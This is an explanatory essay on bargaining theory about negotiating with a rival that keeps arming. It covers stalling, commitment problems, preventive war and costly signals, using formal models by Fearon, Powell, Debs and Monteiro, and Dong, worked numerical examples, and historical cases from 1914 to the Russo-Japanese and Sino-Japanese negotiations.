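# Negotiating with a Rival That Keeps Building: Delay, Commitment and Arms Races

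## What does it mean to negotiate while building?

Negotiating while building means holding talks about limits on a capability, usually a weapon or an army, while at least one of the parties keeps expanding it. States have discussed arms control while their factories produced the missiles under discussion, and companies now call for limits on artificial intelligence while they race each other to develop it. Time spent talking may help the side that is building, which is seldom a concern when haggling over a price. If it does, that side has a reason to prolong the talks without reaching an agreement. Its rival then has to judge whether the builder wants an agreement or more time to build.

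Political scientists approach the problem through bargaining theory, which starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because both sides know beforehand they will lose something by fighting, some settlement should leave both better off than war would. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they fail to reach such a settlement.

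### The bargaining range, and what building does to it

Take two states, A and B, and a disputed province worth 100. If they fight, A can expect to come away with 35 and B with 50, and the war destroys the other 15. A will accept any settlement that gives it more than 35. B will accept any that leaves it more than 50, which means that A's share has to stay below 50. Every split that gives A between 35 and 50 therefore beats war for both. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width, 15, is exactly what the war would have destroyed. (The example assumes that the two can divide the province. Fearon allows that some issues might not admit compromise, but he doubts that this explains many wars, since states can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another.)

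The 35 and the 50 are disagreement payoffs, meaning what each side gets if the talks fail. In *Words of War*, a study of diplomacy during fighting, Eric Min (2025) calls this the "reversion outcome", and negotiation handbooks use the term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The payoff depends on beliefs as well as facts. Min gives the example of a painter who would sell a picture for $500 but turns down $750 because she thinks someone else will pay $1,000. When no such buyer appears, she is left with an unsold picture, which is worse for her than the $750 she turned down.

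Now suppose A builds, and after a year of rearmament a war would give A 50 and B 35, with 15 destroyed as before. The bargaining range for A's share moves to between 50 and 65. A power shift is a change like this in what each side could get if bargaining failed. Here A is the rising side and B the declining side. If the two tend to settle in the middle of whatever range they face, A gets 42.5 by signing today and 57.5 by signing in a year. A year of talks without a deal is therefore worth 15 to A, provided that B neither attacks nor builds in the meantime. If B builds just as fast, the range may not move, even though both sides will have paid for weapons.

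Min points out that many formal models of war let the parties exchange offers in an instant between battles, so nothing changes while the diplomats talk. He argues that negotiating can itself alter what happens after the talks fail, partly because it takes time that armies can use.

B could ask A to promise not to exploit its growing strength, but B would have little reason to trust that promise. If they sign a deal at 42.5 today and A keeps building, A could get 50 by fighting a year later, so it would gain by tearing up the deal and demanding more. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The two sides cannot reach a bargain that both prefer to war, because one of them would later have an incentive to renege and no authority exists to stop it. *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson 2026) contrasts this with a used-car sale, where consumer law and the civil courts hold buyer and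 seller to a signed contract. Under some conditions, B's best reply is a preventive war, an attack now to stop A from becoming stronger later.

A can say that it means no harm, but a statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. Johnson gives an example from the 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut defence spending while claiming that his country was producing bombers and missiles very rapidly. A costly signal is an act that a party with other intentions would avoid because it would lose too much. A could send one by letting B's inspectors into its arms plants, because a government that planned to rearm in secret would risk exposing its plans.

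### Talking for something other than a deal

So far, both sides have negotiated to reach an agreement. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the strategist Fred Iklé observed that governments often have other aims as well. They may need a deal to extend an old arrangement, restore normal relations, redistribute something or set up something new. But they also negotiate for what he called "side effects", results of the talks that do not depend on agreement, such as time, intelligence about the opponent or the approval of an audience. In a passage that Min quotes, Iklé compared governments that negotiate for public approval to the Pharisee at prayer, for whom the gestures are what count.

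Some side effects of talks involve no trickery. Ford and Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, distinguish manipulation from honest uses of talks, such as showing the public at home or abroad that a government is interested in a peaceful solution, even when nobody expects an agreement.

Min built a theory on Iklé's remark. He calls talks sincere when the parties hold them to reach a settlement, and insincere when at least one party holds them mainly for side effects. Many of these side effects involve buying time. Insincere talks may even serve to prevent arms limits. In the early 1970s, several NATO governments wanted to cut their conventional forces, and the United States feared that it would have to make up the difference. It proposed that the alliance negotiate reductions with the Warsaw Pact instead. By Min's account, both Washington and Moscow encouraged the talks in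 the hope that they would languish, and the NATO states largely kept up their military spending throughout.

The definition depends on intentions, so a failed round of talks is weak evidence of insincerity. Only 49 of the 189 wartime negotiations in Min's data directly ended the fighting, and some of the others were honest attempts. Talks can also be insincere without fooling anyone, since both rivals may know that the talks are a pause but disagree about whom it favours. Thucydides describes a one-year truce between Athens and Sparta. In Min's retelling, Sparta accepted it because it thought a taste of peace would weaken the Athenian will to fight, while Athens wanted time to strengthen its defences.

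### Four reasons to keep building

Whether a party wants a deal is a separate question from why it keeps building. A government that would gladly sign an agreement may still have good reasons to keep building during the talks. At least four patterns look the same from the outside, with negotiation and construction going on at once.

**Stalling** is prolonging talks in order to be stronger when they end. In October 1962 Chinese troops overran a string of Indian outposts on the disputed border, and Beijing then proposed terms. Jawaharlal Nehru's government spent weeks asking for technical clarifications, remobilised its troops and renewed the fighting in mid-November. Min interprets the requests for clarification as a stall and credits the renewed fighting with drawing a better ceasefire offer. Most histories describe that fighting as a rout of Indian forces, which China ended by declaring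 a unilateral ceasefire, so the episode is more useful as an example of stalling than as evidence that stalling wins better terms.

**Hedging** means building in case sincere talks fail. A union that quietly fills its strike fund while it bargains over a contract is hedging. It hopes never to spend the money and will sign if the employer makes a decent offer.

**Building for leverage** aims at better terms in the agreement itself. The same union would be doing this if it told newspapers the size of the fund. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would station new American missiles in Western Europe and, in the same decision, offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such missiles. This dual-track policy made the missiles partly a bargaining chip, something a party builds or keeps in order to trade away. A party building for leverage wants its rival to see the programme and believe that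 it can be traded away.

**Building for want of a freeze** happens when each side would stop if the other did, but they have not yet agreed to stop while they talk. Nuclear testing in 1958 comes close to this. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested heavily in the weeks before their test-ban conference opened in Geneva at the end of October. Within days of the opening, all three had stopped, and the pause held until September 1961. They had evidently been able to stop, but had lacked a pause that covered their rivals too.

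### What would tell them apart

The most revealing move is to offer the builder a freeze that both sides can check. A party that builds only because its rival does should accept. A staller should refuse, or discuss the freeze at such length that it never starts, because a freeze removes the whole benefit of delay. But refusal alone does not prove that a party is stalling. A party that builds for leverage will not want to give up its bargaining chip before it gets something in return, and a hedger that has fallen behind may fear that a freeze would lock in its inferiority. A second offer, of good terms available now in exchange for ending the programme, helps to separate these cases. The hedger and the party building for leverage have reason to accept it, while the staller will usually find an objection.

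Internal records are better evidence still, when historians eventually get them. David McGaffey, an American diplomat whom Min quotes, believed that presidents under pressure to act had sometimes opened negotiations in which the negotiators understood that they were not to reach a conclusion. A record of such an instruction would settle whether a government meant to reach an agreement, which its behaviour at the table cannot do.

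Without such records, hedging, leverage and stalling are hard to tell apart, as the 1982 Falklands War shows. Argentina seized the islands in April, and British reinforcements crossed the Atlantic while mediators carried proposals back and forth. Britain may have been hedging, since a settlement would have made a landing unnecessary, or using the reinforcements as leverage. It may also have been stalling to some degree, because its terms stayed close to the prewar status quo and, as Min notes, the talks became irrelevant once the troops arrived. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, later wrote that she had felt almost intolerable pressure to negotiate for its own sake. This suggests that she expected little from the talks, but not that she would have refused an Argentine withdrawal.

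Behaviour during negotiations does carry some information. In *False Negotiations*, Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013) paired 38 students to negotiate online for a week. One student in each pair represented a government agency, and the other a high-tech company that wanted a $400 million grant and freedom from local hiring rules. Ten of the companies earned points for reaching an agreement. The other nine learned that the agency's official would soon retire and be replaced by someone easier to deal with, so they did best by avoiding a deal while keeping the agency from walking out, though nobody told them how to do this.

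Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached agreement, compared with two of the nine pairs with a stalling company. The stallers took longer to answer messages and made their first concrete offer after about 27 minutes of negotiation, compared with about 17 for the sincere companies. They made about half as many statements about the terms (8 against 16.6 on average) and more than twice as many friendly remarks about cooperation (5.4 against 2.2). They also invented obstacles, such as shareholders who would have to be consulted, and four of the nine sent a representative without authority to sign, which no sincere company did. Toward the end they asked for more money. The agencies negotiating with them did not notice the stalling. When rating how far their partner had wanted no agreement at all, agencies gave the stallers 2.2 on a five-point scale and the sincere companies 2.0, a difference well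 within chance.

The experiment had only nine or ten pairs in each group, so it could have missed a moderate ability to detect stalling, and its estimates of the differences in behaviour are rough. The stallers were also waiting for an event outside the talks rather than building something the agency could have watched. A rival with satellites or inspectors has more evidence than chat messages alone provide.

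### Motives mix, and they change

A state that is stalling will usually sign if it is offered enough. In the earlier example, A can expect 42.5 by signing today and 57.5 in a year if its rearmament works. If A thinks the programme has a one in three chance of working, and expects to be back at 42.5 if it fails, waiting is worth 47.5. A would then accept 48 in exchange for a verified end to the programme, and B would keep 52, which is better than the 50 it expects from war. If A's engineers report a breakthrough that raises the chance to two in three, waiting is worth 52.5, and A will reject any offer that B prefers to war. A's leaders and diplomats are the same in both cases, and whether they negotiate sincerely depends on the engineers' report and on what B offers.

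Glozman and colleagues allow that a negotiator may begin in good faith and then find that delay helps, or begin by stalling and then negotiate seriously after an unexpectedly good offer. Min likewise treats sincere and insincere negotiation as ideal types. Even governments that want peace consider what else they can gain from talks in case the talks fail.

The war between Poland and Soviet Russia went through the whole sequence in fifteen months. In July 1919 envoys met in what Min judges was a sincere attempt at peace. They reached no agreement but arranged to meet again in secret, under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges. In August 1920 delegations met in Minsk just as the battle for Warsaw was beginning. Both sides wanted to see who would win, so each proposed conditions it expected the other to reject, and the talks collapsed within a week. Poland won the battle and pushed east. By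 October the Soviet government saw no better option than peace, the Poles had little desire to keep fighting, and the two sides signed an agreement.

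## Why might a rival's growth lead to war instead of a deal?

Stalling helps A, the growing side, only if B keeps negotiating. B, the declining side, can always stop talking and fight while its odds are good. Suppose that neither side is bluffing or has misjudged the odds, and that B knows A is growing, how fast, and what A wants. Even then, the commitment problem can lead them to fight over a province that they could have divided.

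Fearon models this as a series of rounds in which A demands a share and B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war rises after the first round and then stays constant. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will concede without fighting, and B expects this. A can demand nothing in the first round, but it cannot bind itself to demand less later. If B would lose more through those later demands than through war now, it fights in the first round.

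B may be quite sure that A will never attack it and still fear the peace terms it will have to accept later. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled most of the Gulf's oil would have had great leverage over countries that needed it. A doesn't have to be greedy or deceitful for B to have this fear. Even if A sincerely wants to avoid war and B knows it, A will have a reason to ask for more when it can get more.

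B has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year instead of giving in, A would gain nothing by growing and B would have no need to attack now. But both sides know that when next year comes, B will lose less by giving in than by fighting.

Fearon's main historical case is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and so threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in return for peace, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

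### How much growth is too much?

Suppose there are two periods, today and a later one that stands for everything afterwards, and the province in the earlier example yields 1 in each. War today would then give A 0.35 and B 0.50 in each period, while the present division gives A 0.30 and B 0.70. Both sides weight today at 0.2 and the later period at 0.8, so war today is worth 0.50 to B overall.

Call A's war payoff in the later period *w*. When that period comes, B must give A at least *w* to keep it from fighting, and B can keep at most 1 − *w*. If B waits and the present division stands in the meantime, B gets 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × (1 − *w*). This is less than 0.50 once *w* exceeds 0.55, and at that point B prefers war. (A is doing slightly worse today than it would by fighting, but with prospects like these it would rather wait.)

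A can give B the whole province today instead of leaving things as they are. This raises B's payoff from waiting to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1 − *w*), so the cutoff rises to (1 − 0.50)/0.8 = 0.625. If *w* is 0.60, A would willingly make this concession, because it gets nothing today but 0.48 overall, compared with 0.35 from war.

If *w* is above 0.625, nothing A can offer today will stop B from fighting. Suppose *w* is 0.70. Even if A gives B the whole province today, B gets only 0.44 by waiting, so it fights for its 0.50 and A ends up with 0.35. Both would have preferred a permanent split of 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, but A would not settle for 0.40 in the later period, when it could get 0.70 by fighting.

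*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalizes this calculation. No peaceful deal can hold if what the rising side could secure by force next period, discounted to today, exceeds what it could secure now by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus here is the 0.15 that war would destroy, so the condition in the example is 0.8*w* − 0.35 > 0.15, or *w* > 0.625, the same threshold as before. Powell shows that this condition also covers wars that begin because striking first is a large advantage. A state that negotiates instead of striking gives that advantage to its opponent, which is itself a sudden power shift.

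The condition depends on how much A grows per period, so the pace of growth matters as well as its size. Suppose A's strength reaches 0.60 in the second period and 0.70 only in the third, and the three periods have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.64. In the first period, A gives B everything. In the second, A accepts a share as small as 0.20 because it expects to reach 0.70 soon. B then gets 0.52 by waiting, which is better than war, even though A ends up as strong as it would with faster growth.

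Who will set the terms later also matters. In the example, B makes the offers and keeps everything that A's threat of war does not force it to give up. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands and leaves B only what B could get by fighting, which is 0.85 − *w*. The two cutoffs then drop to 0.40 and 0.475. So if A's war payoff grows from 0.35 to 0.50, the two sides stay at peace if B will be making the offers but go to war if A will.

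Better information would not help B here. Many formal accounts attribute war to misjudgement and imply that the parties would settle if they knew each other's strength and resolve. Powell thinks these accounts are a poor fit for the approach to war in 1939. Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after it had become surer. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote to Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Talks that reveal a rival's aims can bring war closer if B would rather fight than satisfy those aims.

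### Caring about the future makes it worse

When power is shifting, caring more about the future makes peace harder to keep, because a generous offer today does less to make up for what B expects to lose later. If the later period had a weight of only 0.5, A could keep the peace by handing over the province today, no matter how strong A was going to become. With a weight of 0.9, war would follow once *w* passed about 0.56. The standard lesson of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the opposite: people who expect to deal with each other again usually cooperate more. In that game, each player gains by cheating once but loses if the other retaliates in later rounds.

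Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this in the laboratory with a version of Fearon's model, paying participants based on their results. One player proposed how to divide a resource. If the other accepted, the pair went on to another round with a fixed, known probability. If the other refused, both paid a cost and a lottery awarded the whole resource to one of them. The lottery odds represented the players' bargaining strength and changed during the game, so one player could see its position getting worse. Tingley varied the probability of another round. The model predicts that players will settle when that probability is low and that bargaining will break down when it is high.

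As the model predicts, more pairs ended in the costly lottery when another round was more likely. Spite or a sense of unfairness could also lead people to refuse offers, but Tingley points out that the model predicts breakdown even without these motives or any concern for reputation. The effect was clearest among players who had had some practice, which seems more consistent with people working out the game than with anger.

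*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a later experiment that varied the size of the shift in power. A rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and its chance of winning a fight increased between them. Declining players chose war less often when the increase was smaller.

Tingley used a laboratory experiment because it is hard to observe how much real leaders care about the future. His results show that people will fight to avoid a decline they cannot otherwise prevent. But the odds in his game changed whatever the players did, so the experiment could not test whether the rising side would have chosen to grow if it had known that growing would lead to a fight.

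### What if the rival chooses to grow?

Populations and economies grow largely regardless of what a rival thinks, but a government can decide not to pay for a weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro based their 2014 article *Known Unknowns* on this difference. They argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, so a theory of preventive war has to explain why a government would make an investment that gets it attacked.

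Suppose A could start a programme, in full view of B, that would raise A's later war payoff to 0.70. B would attack, and A would be left with 0.35, minus whatever it had already spent. By not starting, A can get at least 0.35 without a war. So when B can see what A is doing, A will not attempt growth large enough to provoke an attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace prevails when investment is perfectly visible.

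A programme that A can hide is more tempting. If B gives A 0.35 today and suspects nothing, A gets 0.70 in the later period and 0.63 overall, less the cost of the programme. B knows this, and would attack if it were certain that A was building. But A would not pay to build if it were certain that B would attack regardless. Neither side can therefore act predictably, so A sometimes builds in secret and B sometimes attacks without proof.

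Some of these attacks hit an A that has no programme. In the example, peace gives B 0.65 if A has no programme and 0.37 if it does, while war gives B 0.50. B should therefore attack once it puts the chance of a secret programme above about 54 per cent, and at that threshold there is a 46 per cent chance that it is wrong. If the programme would take A to 0.90, B should attack at 34 per cent, when A probably has no programme. An easier war also lowers the threshold, which would drop to about 36 per cent for the original programme if B could expect 0.55 from fighting. Debs and Monteiro find more generally that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming.

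They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked on ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. On this view the war rested on a factual mistake but was not necessarily irrational, because a government that fears a large enough shift in power will act on a suspicion. Whether officials in Washington really reasoned this way is a historical question that cannot be settled with a model.

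Fearon treated commitment problems and information problems as distinct causes of war, but Debs and Monteiro's argument needs both. B would not mind A's growth if A could commit not to exploit its new power, and A would not try to grow if B could see everything it was doing.

Deterrence works only when B would really attack, and B would rather live with modest growth than fight. In the example, A could build openly to 0.54, and B would have no credible threat to make. B would tolerate more growth if war were very destructive. If fighting would give B only 0.30, it would accept growth to 0.80 even if A conceded nothing today. Something like this may explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, when it knew that a large Soviet nuclear force was coming. President Eisenhower did raise the possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, which Powell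 quotes. He worried that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, Americans might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

B also has reasons not to strike as soon as it sees a programme. The programme may fail on its own, so waiting may avoid a war altogether. In Bas and Coe (2016), *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, one state works on a nuclear weapon and the other sees its efforts and progress imperfectly. Unless they reach a deal, the observer waits, and attacks only when success seems imminent. Because progress and its discovery both depend partly on luck, an observer that sensibly decides to wait may still wait too long and face a finished weapon, or mistake a stalled programme for one that is nearly complete.

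### Paying a rival not to build

Deterrence gives A nothing in return for its restraint, but B may also compensate A. In the example, an agreement about the territory alone fails because A will outgrow it, but an agreement about A's growth need not fail. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side does not simply give up some of its future strength. He starts with a two-period model in which large shifts in power cause war, then lets the two states bargain over military resources as well as territory. With this change, war no longer occurs in the model, however large or rapid the shift would have been.

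The earlier example, in which the programme would take A to 0.70, shows why. If A scraps enough of the programme to stop at 0.50, B gets 0.54 by waiting, even with the present division unchanged, and A gets 0.46. Both do better than in a war. A does not have to promise to behave well later, because even if it bargains as hard as it can, it will have fewer arms to back its demands.

States have made many bargains of this sort. Chadefaux mentions the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, and India and Pakistan's withdrawal of troops from their border in 2002. He also counts French prime minister René Viviani's order on 30 July 1914 to pull troops back ten kilometres from the German border. Germany declared war on France four days later, so giving up an advantage does not always prevent war. Fearon finds the same logic in the older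 European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

This is harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that the agreed distribution of arms stays in place until the next round of bargaining. A real government can rebuild what it scrapped, and unless the rebuilding is slow or B can see it, B faces the original problem again. Chadefaux names third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility (roughly, of exchanging power for other goods) as obstacles that can make such deals not worth making. For instance, a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may expose itself to another. He also finds that bargaining over things that confer power can fail when one state cares more about the future than the other does.

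A deal can fail because the concession itself would make A stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell's analysis suggests that war can become the better choice for B when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or a fortress, would sharply change the military odds. If each slice of territory adds only a little to A's strength, B can keep conceding without ever preferring to fight.

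B has to offer concessions when A can credibly threaten to build. It need not concede anything if A fears a preventive war, because B's threat is then enough, or if the programme would cost A more than it is worth. The political scientist William Spaniel, who developed his argument in a 2019 book on nuclear proliferation, sets out these possibilities in Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*.

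The example can also produce this last case if a programme that would raise A to 0.50 costs A the equivalent of 0.10. B would rather tolerate the programme than fight, so A can build safely and end up with 0.36, while B gets 0.54. B could instead offer A a permanent share of 0.40 on condition that A does not build, which would leave B with 0.60. If A took the first payment and built anyway, it would end up with 0.38, so it has no reason to cheat. B has a reason to keep paying because A could start the programme if the payments stopped. The deal therefore works without trust, and the two sides share the money that the programme would have wasted.

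Bas and Coe are less optimistic in a later article, *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018). They argue that a deal to stop a nuclear programme is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. In the example just given, the saving on the programme is enough to support a deal, but in their theory the builder must also fear punishment. They expect deals either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success, but seldom in between.

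Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, but it must also offer the builder more, because the builder has more to give up by then. A builder that expects the better late offer will therefore turn down the early one and keep building. Offering a rival concessions to stop can thus give it a reason to continue for a while, though it risks B attacking before making the better offer.

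### Why does anyone sit still for it?

This theory makes successful stalling hard to explain. To stall, A needs B to keep talking while A builds. If B can see a build-up large enough to be worth fighting over, B can threaten war, and A should not have started. If the build-up is smaller, B can offer A concessions not to build, and both would gain by settling at once instead of spending a year on talks and weapons. In Bas and Coe's model, the builder does hold out for a later and better offer, but its rival is watching and ready to attack.

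Secrecy, the obvious answer, does not explain the talks. If B knows nothing about a programme, negotiations aren't needed to protect it. If B already suspects one, an invitation to long discussions should make B more suspicious, unless it can believe that the talks are slow for some innocent reason.

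## How can stalling succeed against a suspicious opponent?

A government that wants time to build can stall by pretending to face ordinary delays, since negotiations often run slowly for reasons that have nothing to do with strategy. When Russia and China were working towards the Treaty of Nerchinsk in the 1680s, communication between them took two years. The United States signed trade agreements with Panama, Colombia and South Korea, and Congress then held up all three.

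Dong (2025), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations*, argues that stalling can work even on a wary opponent because the opponent cannot always tell it from an honest delay. B would attack a rival that it knew to be stalling, but it does not want to start a costly war over an honest delay. A therefore hides why the talks are slow, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's theory it hides a weapons programme. The formulas and historical cases below come from an earlier draft, Dong (2023), *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, whose illustrations use the same starting numbers as the running example.

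### Two kinds of rival

A now comes in two types. If the talks drag on, a rising A will have a war payoff of 0.80 in the later period, while a static A will stay at 0.35 whatever happens. A knows its type, but B knows only the probability that A is rising. B's estimate of this probability before the talks begin is called its prior.

A moves first, either stalling or negotiating seriously. Even if A negotiates seriously, there is a 45 per cent chance that something else, such as an illness or a political crisis, will delay the talks. B sees the delay but not its cause. It can then attack, which gives A 0.35 and B 0.50 in both periods, or wait, which leaves the present division of 0.30 and 0.70 in place for now. If there is no delay, B makes an offer at once, and A accepts it or fights. In the later period, B learns which type it faces and makes a last offer, which must match what A could then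 get by fighting.

If A is static, it has no reason to stall. It gets 0.35 from a prompt deal but only 0.34 from a delay, during which it keeps its smaller present share. If A is rising, it also gets 0.35 from a prompt deal, but it gets 0.70 from a delay that B tolerates.

These figures assume that A can grow only if there is a delay. That is a strong assumption, since A could keep building arms after signing a treaty about a province. In an appendix, Dong lets a rising A keep growing after a prompt deal, with some probability of success. With the numbers used here, a rising A still prefers to stall unless that probability is above 97 per cent.

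Once a delay has occurred, B must choose between a certain 0.50 from war and a gamble. Waiting is worth 0.66 to B if A is static and 0.30 if A is rising. The two choices are equally good when B puts the chance of a rising A at 0.16/0.36, or 0.444, and B attacks if its estimate is higher than that. The general formula for this cutoff is

(1 − *w*₂ − *q* − *δ*(*w*₁ − *q*)) / (*δ*(*w* − *w*₁)),

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the war payoffs of A and B today, *q* is A's present share, *δ* is the weight on the later period and *w* is a rising A's war payoff in that period.

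B cares whether A will be stronger after the delay, and A's honesty about the reason for it matters only as a clue to that. If A is rising, it grows just as much during the delay whether its foreign minister is really ill or only pretending.

### If B can see the cause of a delay

Suppose B always learns why the talks are slow. If its prior probability of growth is above 0.444, it attacks after any delay, even one that A did not cause, because it already thinks growth is too likely to risk waiting.

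If B's prior is below 0.444, B waits out delays that A did not cause and attacks after a deliberate delay with probability 0.55. That is just enough to remove the benefit of stalling, because a staller would gain extra time on 45 per cent of attempts, and chance would have given it that time just as often. Several equilibria are possible (sets of strategies that neither side would want to change, given what the other is doing). In the one that both sides should prefer, nobody stalls, no war occurs, and a rising A grows only if a delay happens by chance.

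### If B sees only the delay

A rising A can now stall and blame circumstances. B expects it to. B knows that every rising A will stall and that 45 per cent of static As will run into trouble, so it updates its prior, *r*, with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

belief that A is rising = *r* / (*r* + 0.45 × (1 − *r*)).

If the prior is 0.20, a delay raises B's belief that A is rising to 0.357. This is below the 0.444 threshold for attacking, so B waits, and every rising A that stalls avoids an attack. B knows that more than a third of the delays it tolerates come from rising rivals, but if it attacked after every delay, nearly two thirds of its wars would be against an A that was never going to grow.

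If B's prior is 0.35, a delay raises its belief to 0.545 and B attacks. Stalling always works when the prior is below 0.265, but above that threshold B attacks after every delay. Stalling is therefore risky for a government that can only guess how suspicious its rival is. If a rising A thinks B's prior is 0.25 when it is really 0.28, A will stall with confidence and be attacked.

B's patience also depends on how much A might grow. If A could grow only to 0.60, B would tolerate delay until its prior passed 0.64. If A could grow to 0.90, B would attack once its prior passed 0.20.

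The frequency of innocent delays matters just as much. If they happened in 10 per cent of negotiations instead of 45 per cent, B would attack at any prior above 0.074, whereas at 90 per cent it would attack only above 0.419. Faster communications should therefore have made stalling harder since the seventeenth century, although legislatures still cause many innocent delays.

Hiding the cause from B helps a rising A at low priors and hurts it at moderate ones. At a prior of 0.20, war need not occur whether or not B can see the cause, but hiding it raises the chance that A is rising and grows unopposed from 9 to 20 per cent. Dong describes the effect on war at low priors as a weak decrease, because hiding the cause lowers the risk only relative to worse equilibria, in which some As stall openly and B sometimes attacks them.

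If B's prior probability that A is rising is 0.35, war can be avoided when B can see what caused a delay. If B cannot see the cause and every rising A stalls, war follows 64 per cent of the time, and in 46 per cent of these wars B attacks a static A. Even a rising A would be better off if B could see the cause, because B would then forgive delays that A had not caused. If the prior is above 0.444, B attacks after any delay, whether or not it can see the cause.

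### How long does an excuse last?

An excuse may stop working if it is repeated. Dong extends the model to an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, a rising A's growth succeeds with a fixed probability, say 0.2, and both sides can see when it does.

When another round passes with a delay and no growth, the delay raises B's belief that A is rising, because a rising A always stalls, while a static A meets a delay only 45 per cent of the time. The lack of growth lowers that belief slightly, because a rising A would have had a 20 per cent chance of growing by now. Together they multiply the odds that A is rising (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it is not) by 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8. If B starts with a prior of 0.20, its belief is 0.36 after one delay, 0.50 after two, 0.64 after three, 0.76 after four, 0.85 after five, 0.91 after six and 0.95 after seven.

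The second delay raises B's belief that A is rising above the old cutoff of 0.444, but B does not attack yet, because that cutoff applied to a game in which waiting once let a rising A grow for certain. In the longer game, waiting one more round gives a rising A only a one in five chance of growing, and B can still attack in the next round if nothing has changed. If B plans to attack after the next delay, waiting is worth 0.606 minus 0.114 times its belief, which falls below 0.50 only when the belief passes 0.93. So B waits through six delays and attacks after the seventh. By then a stalling A has had six chances to grow and is 74 per cent likely to have done so.

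B waits less if it has more to lose. If growth would take A to 0.90, the cutoff is 0.82 and B attacks after the fifth delay. Faster growth also makes B attack sooner, but only slightly. If growth succeeded with probability 0.4 per round, the cutoff would drop to 0.65, but B's belief would rise more slowly because a round without growth would be stronger evidence that A was static. B would attack after the sixth delay instead of the seventh, and by then a stalling A would be 92 per cent likely to have finished growing.

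Repeated delay does not always increase suspicion. If innocent delays happened in 85 per cent of rounds, each further delay without growth would make B slightly less suspicious, because a rising A would probably have grown by then. Dong's result therefore requires innocent delays to be rarer than rounds in which a rising A fails to grow. Dong presents the danger of long delays as a main finding in the draft's abstract, but does not mention it in the published abstract. There, Dong claims only that uncertainty about the cause of delay lowers the risk of war under some conditions and raises it under others.

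### Japan waits for Russia, and then for China

Dong compares two negotiations in which Japan had to wait. In one, Japan opened talks with Russia over Manchuria and Korea in August 1903. Russia took 52 days to produce its first counter-proposal and about six weeks to produce its second. When Japan asked why, the Russians answered that the tsar was on holiday, then that the tsarina was ill, and finally that they had to consult the viceroy at Port Arthur. Meanwhile, the viceroy, Yevgeni Alekseev, was recommending that Russia prolong the talks so that it could reinforce Manchuria. In late December the tsar said that time was on Russia's side.

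By late September the Japanese foreign minister, Komura Jutarō, was complaining that Russia seemed to want only delay. In January 1904 Japan's leaders agreed that Russia was refusing to negotiate over Manchuria while it built up its forces there, and they went to war in February.

The timing fits the longer game quite well, since Japan suspected stalling early and acted on the suspicion only months later. But Japan hardly needed to infer from slow replies that Russia was growing, because Russia was pushing ahead with its railways to the Far East, had failed to withdraw from Manchuria as promised and was setting up bases in northern Korea. If Japan expected to face a much stronger Russia, it could have gone to war because of the ordinary commitment problem, without inferring anything from the delays.

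Russia's conduct also shows how hard it can be to tell stalling from innocent delay. The government had divided control of the negotiations between St Petersburg and Port Arthur, so each reply had to pass through a cumbersome chain of officials. This really did slow the talks, and it suited the men who wanted more time.

In January 1915 Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which together would have given Japan control over vital functions of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, persuaded the Japanese minister to meet three times a week instead of daily, pleading poor health and a full schedule. Each meeting lasted three hours, and Lu had his staff spend about an hour of that time serving tea and cigarettes with elaborate courtesy. When the Japanese pressed him for an answer, Lu had to consult the president.

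Chinese diplomats used the time to leak the demands to Britain and the United States. Both reacted mildly at first, but in early May they asked Japan to drop the most intrusive group of demands, and Japan gave up most of that group. Outside support had increased China's bargaining power without China building up its arms.

Dong attributes Japan's patience to its initial belief that China had little chance of gaining strength. The European powers were busy with the First World War, and the early foreign reactions were weak, so Lu's excuses were good enough. Some Japanese officers found the delay exasperating and wanted to use force. Dong takes this as a hint that the government would have fought if it had understood what Lu was doing.

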